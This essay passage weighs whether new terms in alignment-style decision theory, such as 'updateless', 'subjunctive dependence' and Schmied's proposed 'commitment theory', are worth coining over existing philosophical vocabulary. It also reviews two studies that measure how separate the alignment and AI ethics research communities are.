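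"Subjunctive" is also a confusing word for philosophers, who use it for any claim about what would happen if something else did, such as "if she dropped the glass, it would break". Schwarz pointed out that supporters of CDT already agree that subjunctive dependence matters. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what depends on what. The term "logical dependence" would have made that difference clearer.

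### When a new word is worth having

Translation is a reasonable standard for new terms in general. Someone who introduces a term should be able to name a theorem that becomes false, or a recommendation that changes, when the closest existing term replaces it. If they can't, they should use the existing term or at least mention it beside their own.

"Updateless" passes because of the digit of pi example, although people often use it where "*ex ante* optimal" would do. "Subjunctive dependence" clearly passes when the alternative is "causation", and may pass when it is "quasi-causation". "Cartesian frame" doesn't pass, because every theorem about Chu spaces applies to Cartesian frames, though Garrabrant mentioned the older name.

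New words can also keep out unwanted assumptions. "Resolute" suggests that an agent has made a plan and has the willpower to carry it out, but a UDT agent may first hear of the game after the coin has landed. "Binding" suggests a rope or a contract. A researcher may not want to keep reminding herself that these associations don't apply.

This is a good reason for a new word if the assumption would lead readers to a wrong answer. In that case the translation fails too, so the word passes the test. If the old word only has distracting associations, a sentence of explanation is usually better, because readers who know only the new word won't find the older work when they search. New words have associations too. "Updateless" sounds as if the agent ignores what she learns, although her policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. MacAskill's objection about the avocado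 sandwich depended on a similar misunderstanding.

### The proposal to rename the subject

If alignment researchers and philosophers are studying different things, one of the two subjects could have a different name. Elias Schmied proposed this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on his blog, the EA Forum and LessWrong by July 2026. He quotes Christiano on the two communities' projects and MacAskill's remark that FDT isn't playing the same game as its rivals, then asks readers to suppose that writers on LessWrong were never doing decision theory. In his terms, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

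Schmied starts with blackmail, where everyone agrees that someone should commit in advance to refusing if she can, and if a blackmailer who predicts her refusal would then leave her alone. He suggests making one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. On this view, research on UDT and FDT is an attempt to work out what this commitment covers. In the Bomb case, someone who has made the commitment takes the box with the bomb and burns to death, but she doesn't have to say that her choice is rational.

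Schmied thinks people would find the recommendations much less absurd in this form. Academics could accept them without claiming that an agent can change the past or that other versions of her exist. He also thinks it's easier to convince people that they have overlooked something new than that they have misunderstood something familiar.

But he doesn't think the renaming works in the end, because he believes that without metaphysics nobody can justify taking the box with the bomb as the correct decision. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to a series of posts on the subject, presents commitment theory only as a starting point.

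The name "commitment theory" also covers only updatelessness. Schmied leaves the choice between causal and evidential "what ifs" to decision theory, so commitment theory alone doesn't settle what to do when the predictor in Newcomb's problem only checks for a gene. A commenter argued that this choice might matter more, since someone who makes her commitments on evidential grounds may try to cooperate with distant civilizations.

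Schmied says that commitment theory seems to give exactly the same recommendations as Meacham's earlier theory once the two agree on the "what ifs", but he objects that Meacham would still have to call it rational to burn to death. So translating Meacham's theory into commitment theory would preserve what the agent should do and change only whether her act counts as rational. A commenter who prefers Fisher's theory also wondered whether the difference between commitments and dispositions was only verbal.

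That change matters a great deal to Dai. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he objected to giving up the fight over the word "rational". He thinks a core goal of the research is to find an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. He wrote that the new name might win more people over in the short run but would leave the concepts more fragmented and confused in the long run. Schmied answered that rationality could have two facets, and that he meant the new name as a way to begin conversations, not as a view for LessWrong's writers to adopt. When Dai asked whether he had tried it in conversation, Schmied said he hadn't.

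Another commenter there objected to the phrase "changing the past", arguing that an agent's decision can determine how probable a situation was all along but doesn't change what she sees. The ordinary word "changing" does bring in an unwanted assumption here, but another ordinary word, such as "determining", avoids it without new terminology.

In a comment under Schmied's own copy, Yudkowsky objected that the recommendations differ, because a CDT agent who makes the great commitment only becomes "son of CDT" and still disregards predictions made before the commitment. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for people, since nobody was predicting them in enough detail before they committed. That is plausible for people but not for AI systems, because someone may already have a system's code, as in Retro Blackmail. The translation therefore fails in a case that matters to people who build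 agents.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran offered another translation in the same comments. He thinks CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT is about the rational act and FDT is about the rational decision algorithm. He compared them to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they follow the best rules. Easwaran was accepting the different-questions defense, but Yudkowsky rejected it. He said FDT compares the outputs that one fixed algorithm might have, rather than different algorithms that an agent might be given.

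This difference also changes the recommendation in the prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy, where the algorithm with the best causal effects would defect, whereas an FDT agent cooperates. Easwaran's description suits an engineer choosing what to build, but it doesn't quite describe FDT.

Game theorists have also long used "commitment" for moves that restrict a player's later options. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys philosophers' arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of those arguments begin by distinguishing between evaluating actions and evaluating ways of deliberating, which is close to Garfinkel's distinction. People who searched for "commitment theory" would therefore find useful work but might assume that Schmied and the philosophers meant the same thing by "commitment".

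### Measuring the separation

Whether Christiano's condition holds depends on how much the communities need to talk to each other and how much they already do. Two studies have measured something related.

Jan Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected papers and forum posts on alignment in *Researching Alignment Research*. They used a language model to place similar texts close together, then sorted them into five clusters, including one they called alignment foundations. They also trained a classifier on alignment articles and found that it could identify relevant articles they hadn't collected. So alignment writing can be recognized from its text, though perhaps by its subject rather than its vocabulary. The study mapped divisions within alignment research but didn't measure how far the field is from philosophy or economics.

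In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared the AI safety community with the AI ethics community, which deals mostly with present harms such as bias. They examined who wrote papers together, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. They left out everyone with only one paper in the sample because the co-authorship network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyze. That left 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total.

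More than 80% of the collaborations were within one community. How striking this is depends on the sizes of the communities. If they were equally large and people chose their co-authors at random, about 50% of the collaborations would be within one community. If one of them had 90% of the authors, the figure would be

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

even with no separation at all. Roytburg and Miller also found that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the communities, so contact between them depends on relatively few people.

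These results are weak evidence about agent theory. They cover AI ethics and machine learning conferences, but not decision theory, economics, philosophy journals or LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because they thought it showed fuller engagement with other people's research, and because citations are noisy. But the reinvention charge is mostly about what people have read. Barasz and colleagues read and cited economists without writing a paper with them, so a study of co-authorship would miss that contact. It could also miss Levinstein's paper with Soares, because it would exclude Levinstein if that were his only paper in the sample.

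A more direct study would count how often papers on updatelessness cite work on resolute choice, and vice versa. The researchers would have to read the papers as well as search them for keywords, because an author who had reinvented resolute choice wouldn't call it that.
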